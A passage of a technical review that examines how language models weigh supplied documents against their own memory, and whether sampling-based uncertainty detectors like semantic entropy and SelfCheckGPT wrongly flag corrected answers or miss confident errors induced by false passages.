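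Jiang and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on cases where the document was right and the model was wrong, and on cases where the reverse was true. With ordinary decoding, the models answered correctly 59.5% to 91.25% of the time when the document was right, but only 1.0% to 5.25% of the time when it was false. They mostly adopted the document's answer either way. Yuan and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on the false documents to between 0.5% and 1.75%, as expected of a method that assumes the document is trustworthy.

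The new method from Jiang and colleagues checks at each token whether the model is more confident with the document or without it, and shifts the probabilities towards the more confident side. It raised accuracy on false documents to between 15.75% and 33.25%, and lowered accuracy on correct ones by at most 3.75 percentage points. But the test favours this method, because it counts a fact as wrongly remembered if the model misses it under all three wordings of the question. That also happens when the model is guessing, in which case it is wrong with low confidence. A model that firmly remembers Alder after Brook has taken over would be wrong with high confidence, and the method could shift its answer back to Alder.

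### Hedged answers and answers that name both people

Real models don't always reply with a bare name. Suppose that the ten samples with the announcement are:

- five that say "Brook"
- three that say "According to the announcement, Brook"
- two that say "Alder was the chair, but the announcement names Brook"

Semantic entropy can be high even when a reader would probably say that all ten samples support Brook. It groups two answers together only if each entails the other. The claim that Brook is the chair does not entail that an announcement says so, and an announcement can say so without being true. Under strict entailment, the three wordings can therefore end up in three clusters, with an entropy of 1.03 instead of 0. That is more than any split between two answers could produce, even though no sample favours Alder.

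Lenient clustering can cause the opposite error. Suppose the first sample includes both names without choosing between them, and the entailment model treats it as equivalent to either name. The method compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster, so the Alder samples and the Brook samples can all join the first sample's cluster. The entropy is then 0 even if the other samples are evenly split between the two names.

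Hedging also affects the consistency score, because it changes the claim being checked. "According to the announcement, Brook is the chair" is true even if the announcement is forged. Samples that support it show only that the model reads the announcement the same way each time. With the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT, a sample that names both people could get any of the three possible values, depending on how the judging model replies.

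Answers that match neither the correct answer nor the false one in the supplied source can be common. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models, three of them with built-in reasoning, on 100 well-known and 100 obscure facts. The conversation first gave the model's own answer. The user then mentioned a source with a false answer and asked the model to think step by step. On the obscure facts, the share of answers that matched neither ranged from 22% for Llama 4 Maverick to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

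This group includes hedges, answers with several names, new errors and replies that the software failed to parse. Gemini's share was high partly because it invented third answers, such as Venice for a birthplace. Turning on reasoning hardly changed the share, which went from 46% to 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 51% to 50% for Gemini. In a related comparison, GPT-4o gave such answers 34% of the time at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.

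The form of the question probably matters more. In the author's earlier experiment, which used a similar two-turn conversation but didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, four of the five models gave such answers at most 5.9% of the time. That experiment also included well-known facts, and it searched each answer for the expected names, so it may have counted some answers that named both people as choosing one.

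Semantic entropy can exceed ln 2 when some samples give an answer other than the two in conflict. If six samples name Brook, two name Alder and two name two different other people, the entropy is 1.09, compared with 0.67 for a 6/4 split. Brook's consistency score stays at 0.4 because it doesn't depend on how the disagreeing samples divide.

Some tasks require an answer that names both candidates. In one of the tasks that Sun and colleagues designed, the model receives two contradictory passages and should report both answers and explain the contradiction. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 59.7 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. A detector for such a task should treat "the sources disagree" as a separate meaning instead of assigning it to the cluster for either name.

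Written-out reasoning makes answers even harder to compare. Jeripity Venkata collected 71 pairs in which the same model reached opposite conclusions about the same question under different instructions. After removing phrases such as "the document says", the texts had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same conclusion and 0.140 for random pairs. In one pair, Claude gave the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both replies, then accepted a false claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. Comparing whole responses by similarity could count such a pair as agreement, which is another reason to extract the final answer first.

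### What makes a model follow the document

Most published experiments on following rates generate one answer per question at temperature 0. A rate of 99% then means that the context answer was the model's top answer for 99% of the questions. On any one of those questions, the model might name Brook in every sample, which gives an entropy of 0, or in only six out of ten, which gives 0.67. The rates below therefore show what influences models, but they cannot be used as f in the formulas above.

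The five-model study by Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, films, books and similar subjects. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one claiming that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*. The table compares three ways of presenting that sentence. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After the model's own answer, obscure facts | After the model's own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
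|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the false sentence, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how well known the fact was. They followed it less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on well-known facts in this condition, but its results give that figure for obscure ones.) It mattered that the answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, since GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user instead wrote "You said" followed by the answer.

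The instruction had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, all five followed the document in 100% of the scored answers. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three commercial models followed the document about one time in ten or less. A developer can therefore change the detectors' scores by rewording the prompt while keeping the same model, question and document.

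The plausibility of the passage also affects accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while a passage was in the prompt. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. When asked to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. This is much worse than the 100% above, but the tasks were harder because the models had to interpret whole passages and choose among four options, whereas the PopQA questions only required them to copy a name.

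Differences in plausibility may explain why two earlier studies disagree. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed one about 96% of the time. Longpre's group replaced a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original answer, while Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the new answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference in coherence but did not test it directly. The two studies also used different models, and in most cases in the experiment above, models followed an assertion with no supporting detail more than 90% of the time.

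Supplying more evidence for the same answer usually makes a model more likely to give that answer. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models given 50 to 100 retrieved passages fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. The additional text may not need to contain anything new. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage helped models answer from it about as much as, or more than, adding an explanation of the contradiction. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, explanations did more harm than repetition. The errors that remained after repetition disproportionately favoured the answer that appeared most often in the prompt. Ten copies of a forged announcement could therefore produce more agreement among the samples than one copy, even though they are no better as evidence.

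In reasoning models, memory can influence answers less directly. In *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions about Wikipedia excerpts and about copies with invented names, dates and numbers. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the text, every model did worse on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the fact from the original article. Nearly all the wrong answers matched neither version.

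A fully invented excerpt doesn't strictly contradict a model's memory, since the model has learned nothing about the invented people. Tighidet and colleagues therefore also replaced only some of the details, so that false claims appeared next to familiar names. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as it rose further. The mixed texts, which come closest to a real conflict, were harder for the model than entirely unfamiliar ones.

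Longer reasoning did not remove the effect. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between original and invented texts was 3.10 points at low reasoning effort and 4.36 points at high effort, and the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. For questions that involve calculation or inference, a model of sampled answers should therefore include a share of errors that match neither the supplied evidence nor the language model's memory.

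### Measuring prior strength

Prior strength is how concentrated a model's answers are on one memory answer without the document. Sampling the bare question several times measures it most directly and gives the H₀ in the earlier formula. Many studies use a substitute that takes less computation.

Jeripity Venkata estimated how often models had seen a subject in training from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, assuming that popular subjects appear more often. In the two-turn condition, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31% to 40% for each unit increase in the logarithm of page views. For Gemini, this relationship disappeared in some of the additional checks.

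A few documents were so implausible that they may have exaggerated the effect. One named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The relationship was weaker but still significant without the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone.

Page views measure a subject's fame, but a model may know of a famous person without knowing a particular fact about them. In the later study, Jeripity Venkata found that page views did not predict whether models followed a false source within the group of obscure subjects, but that models were more likely to follow it when they rated their own confidence lower. These ratings were only slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.134), so asking a model how sure it is doesn't replace sampling.

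Another substitute is how often editors revise an entry, on the assumption that frequently changing facts leave contradictory versions in the training data. On PopQA, Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits did not correlate with page views or help to predict resistance. PopQA mostly contains stable facts about creative works, so this result is weak evidence about questions whose answers change, such as who chairs an organisation.

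The DYNAMICQA experiments did include changing facts, and their results fit poorly with the idea that documents are less likely to change a model's answer when its memory is concentrated on one answer. Jeripity Venkata reports that resistance to documents had a correlation of 0.27 in absolute terms with whether a fact changes over time, 0.10 with popularity, and only 0.003 with the semantic entropy of the model's memory. Augenstein, whose group ran the experiments, concludes that the field needs new measures of conflict within a model's memory.

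H₀ and f therefore need separate measurements. A model that always answers Alder without the announcement might switch to Brook every time with it, or hardly ever, and that consistency may not predict which.

There is some evidence that models are less likely to follow a false document when their memory is correct. When the user reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. The experiment used only false sentences, so it could not test whether the models would accept a true correction more readily.

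### Entropy neurons

Researchers have also looked for parts of a model that affect both entropy and the choice between document and memory. Entropy neurons are a small group of neurons that change how spread out the next-token probabilities are but have little effect on how the tokens rank. They could matter for sampling-based detectors because a wider spread makes the samples more varied even if the most probable answer stays the same. If the probabilities of Brook and Alder went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the answer at temperature 0 would still be Brook, but the semantic entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.61.

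Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying of claims from the prompt. They gave models a false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model completed it from the prompt, from memory or in some other way. They then replaced the neurons' activity with its average value and repeated the test.

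Disabling 12 neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, switched only 0.4% of the answers that had come from memory to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were disabled. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Other models also copied from the prompt more after the change, with a shift of 6.2% in Llama 3 8B.

The effect is larger than chance but far too small to explain why following rates range from under 10% to nearly 100% depending on the instruction. Tighidet and colleagues also generated every answer at temperature 0, so their results can show when the top answer changes, but not when the spread of answers changes and the top answer stays the same. Testing whether entropy neurons affect SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy during a conflict would require repeating the experiment with several sampled answers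 per prompt.

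## Whether correct answers that follow the context get flagged

When the announcement is genuine, Brook is the right answer even though the model learned Alder. An obvious objection to detectors that compare samples is that they will flag Brook in exactly this case, and so raise a false alarm whenever a document corrects the model. The objection depends on three premises:

- A conflict between the document and the model's memory makes the sampled answers vary.
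- Correct answers taken from the document suffer from this variation, so they score worse than correct answers the model already knew.
- The variation is large enough to push their scores over the detector's threshold.

All three have to be true of the same answers. For example, if a document increased the variation on average, but mainly where the model answered wrongly, the extra variation would help the detector.

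### Whether a conflict makes the answers vary

A conflict makes the sampled answers vary only if the model sometimes follows the document and sometimes doesn't. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion from information theory in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*. They define uncertainty as the entropy of the response given the question and the retrieved text. They compare how much the text contradicts what the model has learned with how much new information it adds. If one clearly outweighs the other, the model settles on either its memory or the document, and the uncertainty approaches zero. Uncertainty is high only when the two are nearly balanced.

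The derivation is loose. One step treats a probability as proportional to the difference between the two quantities, although that difference can be negative. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can measure the difference explicitly in a black-box model. Still, the conclusion agrees with the earlier entropy formula for two answers.

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) measured how semantic entropy changes when a model is given a passage. The researchers asked three models of about 7 billion parameters for one-word answers, with and without a Wikipedia passage, and drew ten samples each time. The questions covered static facts, which had no recorded edits in Wikidata; changing facts, which had several; and disputable facts, which came from edit disputes on controversial Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average semantic entropy without and with a passage.

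| Facts | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.71 → 15.57 | 11.49 → 11.76 | 10.43 → 10.59 |
| Changing | 17.35 → 15.39 | 11.74 → 10.77 | 11.09 → 10.53 |
| Disputable | 18.97 → 16.58 | 12.42 → 11.66 | 10.40 → 10.96 |

The values are far above ln 10, or 2.30, because the researchers used the older estimator from Kuhn and colleagues, which is not capped at that value. Entropy fell in six of the nine comparisons. It rose on static facts by 2.3% for Mistral and 1.5% for Qwen2, and on disputable facts by 5.5% for Qwen2. For Llama-2, it fell by 11% to 13% on all three kinds of fact.

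The researchers suggest that on static facts the passage introduced a competing answer where there had been none. The averages can't confirm this because they appear to pool true and false passages. The researchers asked the model each of the 2,500 static questions twice, once with the original passage and once with a copy in which they had replaced the answer with a similar name. The paper gives a single entropy with context for all 5,000 instances, and that average would not show whether entropy rose with the altered passages and fell with the original ones.

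Few of these questions can have tested a firm and correct memory, because the models answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions correctly without a passage. With a passage, the reported accuracy was 68% to 85%, but this measures faithfulness to whichever passage the model received. An answer that agreed with an altered passage was counted as correct even though it was false.

Another analysis in the same work compared, for changing facts, instances in which the model adopted the passage's answer with instances in which it kept its own contrary one. For Qwen2, the adopted answers tended to have higher entropy, as the objection predicts. When entropy with the passage supplied was one standard deviation higher, the chance of adoption was about 8 percentage points higher. For Mistral, it was 2 points higher, and for Llama-2 it was 4 points lower. (These figures treat the regression coefficients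 as changes in probability, which fits because each intercept matches the model's share of adopted answers.) Some of the passages were again false, so the result concerns answers that follow the context, whether or not they were correct.

### Five rules for how uncertainty should change

Soudani and colleagues come closer to testing the objection because they separate right answers from wrong ones. They propose five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a document is added to the question.

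| Axiom | Answers without and with the document | What the document supports | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Same | That answer | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Same | A different answer | Rise |
| Positively changed | Different | The new answer, against the old one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Different | The old answer, against the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Same | Neither, because it is unrelated | Stay about the same |

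The rules assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. The two rules for changed answers follow from the further principle that a true answer should always have lower uncertainty than a false one. That standard is demanding, since a detector that met it for every pair of answers would have an AUROC of 1. Soudani and colleagues base the other three rules on intuition and note that the list omits some cases, such as a model that changes its answer when the document contradicts both versions.

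If a genuine announcement makes the model switch from Alder to Brook, the case is positively changed. If the model keeps answering Alder, the case is negatively consistent. The rules assume the document is true, so they don't cover a forged announcement.

The researchers tested two models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral 7B, on about 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open, a set of real Google searches. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and graded the most likely answer. Documents came from three retrieval systems, including Contriever, which finds passages by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In two other conditions, they supplied a gold document, chosen as the right source for the question, or a random irrelevant one.

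The study tested six other measures besides semantic entropy. Three of them use only the similarity between the sampled answers and ignore the model's token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT was not tested, but these three are the measures in the study most similar to it.

In the main analysis, the researchers checked the rules against reference answers, not the documents, so "positively changed" means that the answer was wrong without the document and right with it. A second version used an entailment model to compare each answer with the document. The result was similar, and the average entropy for this group fell from 4.99 to 3.05 on PopQA with the gold document.

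### Wrong answers that a document corrected

If the objection is right, answers in the positively changed group should have high scores after the correction. In the main PopQA analysis, Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy in this group fell from 4.88 to 3.05 when the researchers added the gold document. With documents retrieved by Contriever, entropy fell for 92% of the corrected answers on NQ-open, 85% on TriviaQA and 94% on PopQA. For Mistral, the shares were 91%, 91% and 95%.

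A score can fall and still be higher than that of other correct answers, so a fall alone is not enough to tell whether correct answers that follow the context get flagged. The next table compares all the groups the researchers formed by correctness, using Llama2-chat and the gold document.

| Answer without → with the document | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 4.80 → 3.82 | 3.74 → 3.39 | 4.68 → 3.11 |
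| Wrong → right | 5.50 → 3.54 | 4.97 → 3.29 | 4.88 → 3.05 |
| Wrong → same wrong answer | 5.57 → 4.84 | 4.90 → 4.64 | 4.39 → 4.11 |
| Right → wrong | 4.92 → 4.50 | 4.30 → 4.34 | 4.83 → 3.69 |

With the document in the prompt, the corrected answers had the lowest average entropy of the four groups on every dataset, lower even than answers the model had already got right without the document. Mistral showed the same order on NQ-open and PopQA. On TriviaQA, its corrected answers averaged 3.36, slightly above the 3.24 for answers that were right both with and without the document.

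By these averages, correct answers do not score worse when they replace an answer from memory. A threshold between the averages for right and wrong answers, such as 4.2 on NQ-open, would probably not flag the typical corrected answer.

The failures occurred with wrong answers, whose uncertainty should have risen. With Llama2-chat and Contriever, semantic entropy rose in only about a third of cases where the model repeated a wrong answer (34% on NQ-open, 36% on TriviaQA and 32% on PopQA). When the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, entropy rose in 36%, 55% and 29% of cases, respectively. These failures lead to missed errors and can't cause correct answers to be flagged.

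The document lowered entropy less often for answers that were right both with and without it than for answers it corrected. Among answers that were right both times, entropy fell in 77% of cases on NQ-open, 72% on PopQA and 50% on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, these answers started with low average entropy, so it had less room to fall. Entropy should also have less room to fall when the model is certain of a wrong answer.

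### How much of the fall comes from having any document

Some of the fall in entropy may have nothing to do with the evidence in the document. Across all PopQA questions, Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy was 4.86 without a document, 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with the gold one. The drop with an irrelevant document was thus 29% of the drop with the gold one. For Mistral, the three averages were 5.66, 3.73 and 3.26, which puts the same percentage at 80%.

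Soudani and colleagues conclude that the methods give lower uncertainty when the prompt includes a document, without properly accounting for the document's relevance. There are exceptions in their results. On TriviaQA, an irrelevant document slightly raised Llama2-chat's average entropy, from 4.39 to 4.48. When the irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, average entropy rose on all three datasets, for example from 3.90 to 4.32 on PopQA. The model's overall average fell on PopQA and NQ-open, so the decrease must have come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer.

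Also, only the prompt with a document limited the answer to ten tokens. The paper's formula for semantic entropy multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A shorter answer has fewer factors below 1, so it tends to get a higher probability and a lower entropy, even if the model is no more certain of the fact.

The length limit could also affect which answers count as corrected. The researchers say they graded answers by exact match with the reference answer. That rule would mark "Old Trafford" right and "The stadium is called Old Trafford" wrong. If a model gave the long form without the document and the short form with it, the question would enter the wrong-to-right group even though the first answer was also correct.

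Both problems have less effect on the comparison between corrected answers and answers that were right both times, because the final scores for both groups come from the prompt with the document. Questions placed in the wrong group could still make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, got a different result with a different measure. They turned each task into a multiple-choice question and used conformal prediction, which needs no repeated samples. The method starts with the probability the model gives each option. It then uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off at which the options that pass include the right one at a chosen rate. For a new question, it keeps every option that passes, and a larger set means more uncertainty.

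On HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, Nguyen and colleagues looked separately at questions the model got wrong without retrieval. Adding documents raised accuracy on these questions but left the average set size unchanged. That average includes questions the model still got wrong, so smaller sets for the corrected answers could have offset larger sets for the rest.

HealthVer also seems to be an unusually hard case. With the simplest retrieval method, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the full dataset rose from 45% to 54%, while the average set grew from 2.62 to 2.65 options. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, accuracy rose from 45% to 70% and the average set shrank from 2.59 to 1.94. Across the retrieval methods, higher accuracy went with smaller sets (correlation −0.76).

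Irrelevant text had the opposite effect in this benchmark, where adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones made most methods less accurate and less certain on a task about a large code repository and on fact-checking in dialogues. In the experiments by Soudani and colleagues, the irrelevant document was the only one in the prompt, so it had no useful evidence to obscure.

The set size cannot replace semantic entropy or the consistency score, because a model that chooses among listed options can't hedge, name two people or invent a third answer, all of which change the scores of sampled text. But the HealthVer result shows that a document can correct a model's answers without making the model look more certain overall.

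### From averages to false alarms

None of these three studies gives a false-alarm rate for SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy. The averages nevertheless limit how high the rate could be.

Deg, one of the similarity measures that Soudani and colleagues tested, is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs among the ten samples. If similarity is 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't, Deg is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, disagree. It is 0 when all ten agree, 0.18 for a 9/1 split, 0.32 for an 8/2 split and 0.48 for a 6/4 split.

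Llama2-chat's corrected answers with the gold document had an average Deg of 0.032 on PopQA. A detector that flags a discrete semantic entropy of 0.5 or more, computed from ten samples, would therefore flag at most 10% of them. Ten samples reach that threshold only if they split 8/2 or more evenly, which requires a Deg of at least 0.32. If more than a tenth of the corrected answers had a Deg that high, the average would exceed 0.032.

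With ten samples and a consistency score threshold of 0.25, a detector flags the most common answer only if seven or fewer samples support it. In that case, Deg is at least 0.42.

| Dataset | Average Deg of corrected answers | At most this share reaches an entropy of 0.5 | At most this share reaches a consistency score of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 0.051 | 16% | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 0.079 | 25% | 19% |
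| PopQA | 0.032 | 10% | 8% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. The limits hold exactly only if the similarity model is perfect. A real one may score two different names as partly similar, which would lower Deg and make the limits too strict. The limits for the consistency score also assume that the user sees the most common answer. Even with some allowance for these errors, a detector with such thresholds would have passed most of the corrected answers in this experiment.

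If a system generates its displayed answer at temperature 0, it will usually show the more common of the two answers. In that case, Brook appears only if the model names Brook in at least half of its answers. The detector then flags Brook if the following rate is below about 80% at an entropy threshold of 0.5, or below 75% at a consistency threshold of 0.25. False alarms on Brook therefore occur only when the model usually follows the announcement but still answers from memory more than about a fifth of the time at the entropy threshold, or more than a quarter at the consistency threshold.

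A stricter threshold widens this range. If a developer flags any disagreement in order to catch every error, even a 9/1 split in favour of Brook will be flagged. The objection is therefore stronger for medical or legal systems, where a developer might accept many false alarms, than for a system that flags only the most doubtful answers.

### Firm memories that the averages could hide

The results so far come mostly from questions on which the model had been guessing. EigV, another of the similarity measures, works like a count of distinct meanings, equalling 1 if all ten samples are fully similar and growing as they diverge. On questions that Llama2-chat answered wrongly without Contriever's documents and correctly with them, the documents lowered average EigV from 3.6 to 1.2 on NQ-open, from 3.6 to 1.3 on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 1.1 on PopQA.

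In the running example, the model names Alder every time without the announcement, so its EigV would start at the minimum of 1 and could not fall. But EigV fell for 89% of the corrected answers on NQ-open, 86% on TriviaQA and 93% on PopQA. The model had therefore started with ten identical wrong answers on at most 11%, 14% and 7% of these questions. It may have started with the same wrong answer in different wordings on a few more, since small differences in similarity can also make EigV fall.

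A minority of this size could have a very high false-alarm rate without changing the averages much. For example, of 100 corrected answers, 93 might have replaced guesses and 7 might have replaced firm memories. If the document makes the samples unanimous in the 93 cases and splits them 6/4 in the other 7, a detector with an entropy threshold of 0.5 would flag the 7 and no others. The false-alarm rate would be 7% overall and 100% for answers that replaced firm memories.

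These invented figures closely match the published ones. The average Deg would be 0.034, and Soudani and colleagues report 0.035 for Llama2-chat's corrected answers on PopQA with Contriever. EigV would fall in 93% of cases, the same share as reported. Many other patterns would give the same averages, so the match is not evidence that such splits occurred. But it shows that the objection could be entirely right about firm memories even if these results show no sign of it.

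The *DYNAMICQA* results can't fill this gap. The small rises in entropy on static facts could come from passages disturbing a few firm memories, but false passages or chance would explain them equally well. The paper compares entropy before the passage with how readily the model adopts the passage's answer, but doesn't report the change in entropy separately for firm and weak memories.

A proper test of the objection would need questions on which the model gives the same outdated answer every time, each paired with a true document containing the new answer. The experiment would draw several samples from each prompt with its document and use a threshold chosen beforehand on ordinary questions. It would then compare the share of correct new answers above that threshold with the share for facts that the model knew only vaguely. The altered passages in *DYNAMICQA* could help measure how much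 the samples vary, but not false alarms, because an answer that follows an altered passage is wrong.

The mix of questions also affects how well the existing results apply to other systems. Llama2-chat and Mistral 7B are small by current standards and didn't know many of the facts in these datasets. A larger model has fewer such gaps, so a larger share of its wrong answers may be facts that it learned well but that have since changed. Such facts would also be more common if a company used retrieval mainly to supply recent announcements. In either case, the overall false-alarm rate would move from the rate for guesses towards the rate for firm memories, which none of these experiments measured.

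## Wrong answers that get low uncertainty scores

A conflict can also lead the model to give ten identical wrong answers. In the running example, if the announcement is forged, the model may adopt it and name Brook in every sample. If the announcement is genuine, the model may keep its outdated memory and name Alder in every sample. In both cases the discrete semantic entropy is 0 and the consistency score of the main answer is close to 0, so the wrong answer passes.

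The samples don't have to be unanimous, since a 9/1 split also passes at an entropy threshold of 0.5. The table assumes that there are ten samples, that the model names Brook with a fixed probability when the prompt contains the forged announcement, and that the answer shown to the user is Brook.

| Probability of naming Brook | Chance that the detector misses the error |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
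| 0.99 | 99.6% |

The same figures apply to a model that names Alder with these probabilities despite a genuine announcement.

The wording of the prompt affects whether a model is more likely to accept a false document or reject a true one. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, some models rejected most false documents when told to use their own knowledge, but they might also reject true ones under that instruction.

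### Passages rewritten to mislead

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested how models respond to false context by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several Wikipedia passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Both datasets include supporting passages, which the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite to point to a plausible wrong answer.

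The experiment used three models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, which is designed mainly for Arabic. Each produced 15 answers per question without a passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini judged which answers were correct. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers used the misleading passages on questions that the models had consistently answered correctly without one. The experiment therefore tests firm, correct memories, which most other studies of documents and uncertainty do not.

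The share of correct answers per question varied widely without a passage, peaked near 1 with the correct passage, and was concentrated near 0 with the misleading passage. On many questions, hardly any of the 15 answers given with the misleading passage were right. Zhou and colleagues present these results as density plots without percentages, so the exact size of the shift is unknown.

Some questions went from mostly right answers without a passage (more than 60% of samples correct) to mostly wrong answers with the misleading one (less than 40% correct). A useful uncertainty score should rise on these questions, but in all three models the scores became more tightly grouped and tended to fall. The effect was strongest in Gemma, while Fanar's average may have moved only slightly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tested only on Natural Questions, stayed about as uncertain as before. Uncertainty also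 fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, so a lower score could accompany either a correction or a new error.

This uncertainty measure is not semantic entropy. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits, the uncertainty of a token is

K / Σ_k (a_k + 1)

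An answer's score is the average of its ten lowest token values, so it reflects the tokens the model is most confident about. In one example, Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen who the president of the United States was, with and without a false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election. The formula gives 0.045 without the claim and 0.033 with it when applied to the five logits listed for each prompt.

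This measure can fall without the samples agreeing more. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the measure but leaves all the probabilities the same, so the sampled answers would vary as much as before. Answer length can also affect the measure, because a longer answer has more tokens from which to take the ten lowest values. Only the prompts with passages asked the model to cite its source, so the answers with and without passages may have differed in length.

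The counts of correct answers are more informative about semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT because they come from repeated samples. If almost none of the 15 answers are right and the passage points to one particular wrong answer, most samples probably repeat that answer, and both scores will be low. But "mostly wrong" also includes questions with five right answers out of 15. Their entropy would be at least 0.64, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag them.

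The prompt told the models to answer only from the sources, which probably made the errors more uniform than they would be in many real systems. All five of Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document every time when given this instruction.

### How often false documents succeed

Models resist false evidence more often when the prompt is neutral. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Documents containing false claims overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that had been right with clean documents. False documents were worse than none for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 27% of the questions correctly with false documents, 42.3% without documents and 98.6% with clean ones.

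Yang and colleagues scored one answer per question in each condition and did not measure uncertainty, so their results don't show how many of the overturned answers would have recurred in every sample. Zhou's AUROC values come from trivia, maths and common misconceptions, without misleading passages. Neither study reports a detection rate for semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT on deliberately false documents.

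Systems that use entropy to choose between passages provide indirect evidence that wrong answers can get low uncertainty scores. *LODESTAR* (2026) compares its method with a selector that prefers the passage whose answer has the lowest entropy. On some questions, the selector picks a wrong passage over one that supports the right answer. The paper proposes adding a warning to the prompt about how a passage might mislead the model. The warning raised entropy by an average of 0.258 when the model answered wrongly from a passage and by only 0.007 when it answered correctly.

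So some false answers have low entropy partly because the prompt gives the model no reason to doubt the passage. However, the three versions of the warning raised the mean F1 score only slightly, from 0.515 with plain entropy selection to between 0.528 and 0.539.

False context can also come from the model itself, because what it has already written becomes part of the input for the next sentence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first claims.

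A false first sentence may thus act like a forged document, making later errors more uniform. The comparison is only correlational, since later claims in a run may concern different kinds of facts. But it suggests that in any system that feeds a model's earlier answers back into the prompt, an error that a detector could have caught may lead to several that it can't catch.

### Answers that contradict the supplied text

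*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that answers contradicting a document can get low uncertainty scores. It distinguishes extrinsic hallucinations, which arise when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, from intrinsic ones, which contradict or go beyond the supplied text. The experiments tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question at temperature 1.

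For missing knowledge, they used questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that don't exist. For intrinsic errors, they used three datasets:

- SQuAD v2 questions whose passage does not contain the answer
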